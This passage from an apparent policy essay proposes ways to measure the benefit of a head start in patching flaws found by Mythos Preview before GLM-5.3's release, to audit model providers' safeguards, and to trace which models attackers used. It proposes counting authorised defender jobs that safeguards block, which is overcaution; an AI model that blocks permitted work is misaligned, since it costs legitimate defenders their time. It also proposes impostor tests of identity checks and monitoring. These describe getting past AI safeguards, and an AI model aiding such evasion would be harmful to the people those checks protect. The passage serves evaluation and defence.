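Anthropic and its partners could measure what the four-month head start achieved. They would list the flaws that partners found with Mythos Preview and count how many had a fix on most users' machines when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Someone would then run GLM-5.3 on the unpatched versions of the software to see how many of the same flaws it can exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it could exploit 3,000 and most users had installed fixes for 2,000 of those. The head start would have prevented GLM-5.3 from exploiting up to 2,000 flaws on most users' machines, and the other 1,000 would need urgent fixes.

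Providers could test their identity checks by hiring people to apply with false credentials, then recording how many get in and how much a successful impostor can do before monitoring catches them. They could also run a set of genuine, authorised jobs to measure how much the safeguards hinder defenders. Each provider would publish the share of these jobs that its safeguards blocked and the hours that users lost, separately for ordinary and verified accounts.

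Investigators would also have to record which model an attacker used and how they got it, when the evidence allows. An attacker may have used a general model, a verified account, a stolen account or downloaded weights, and each calls for a different response. Stolen accounts would justify stricter login rules, for example. If most attackers were using open-weight models, further checks on customers of closed models would mainly slow down defenders.
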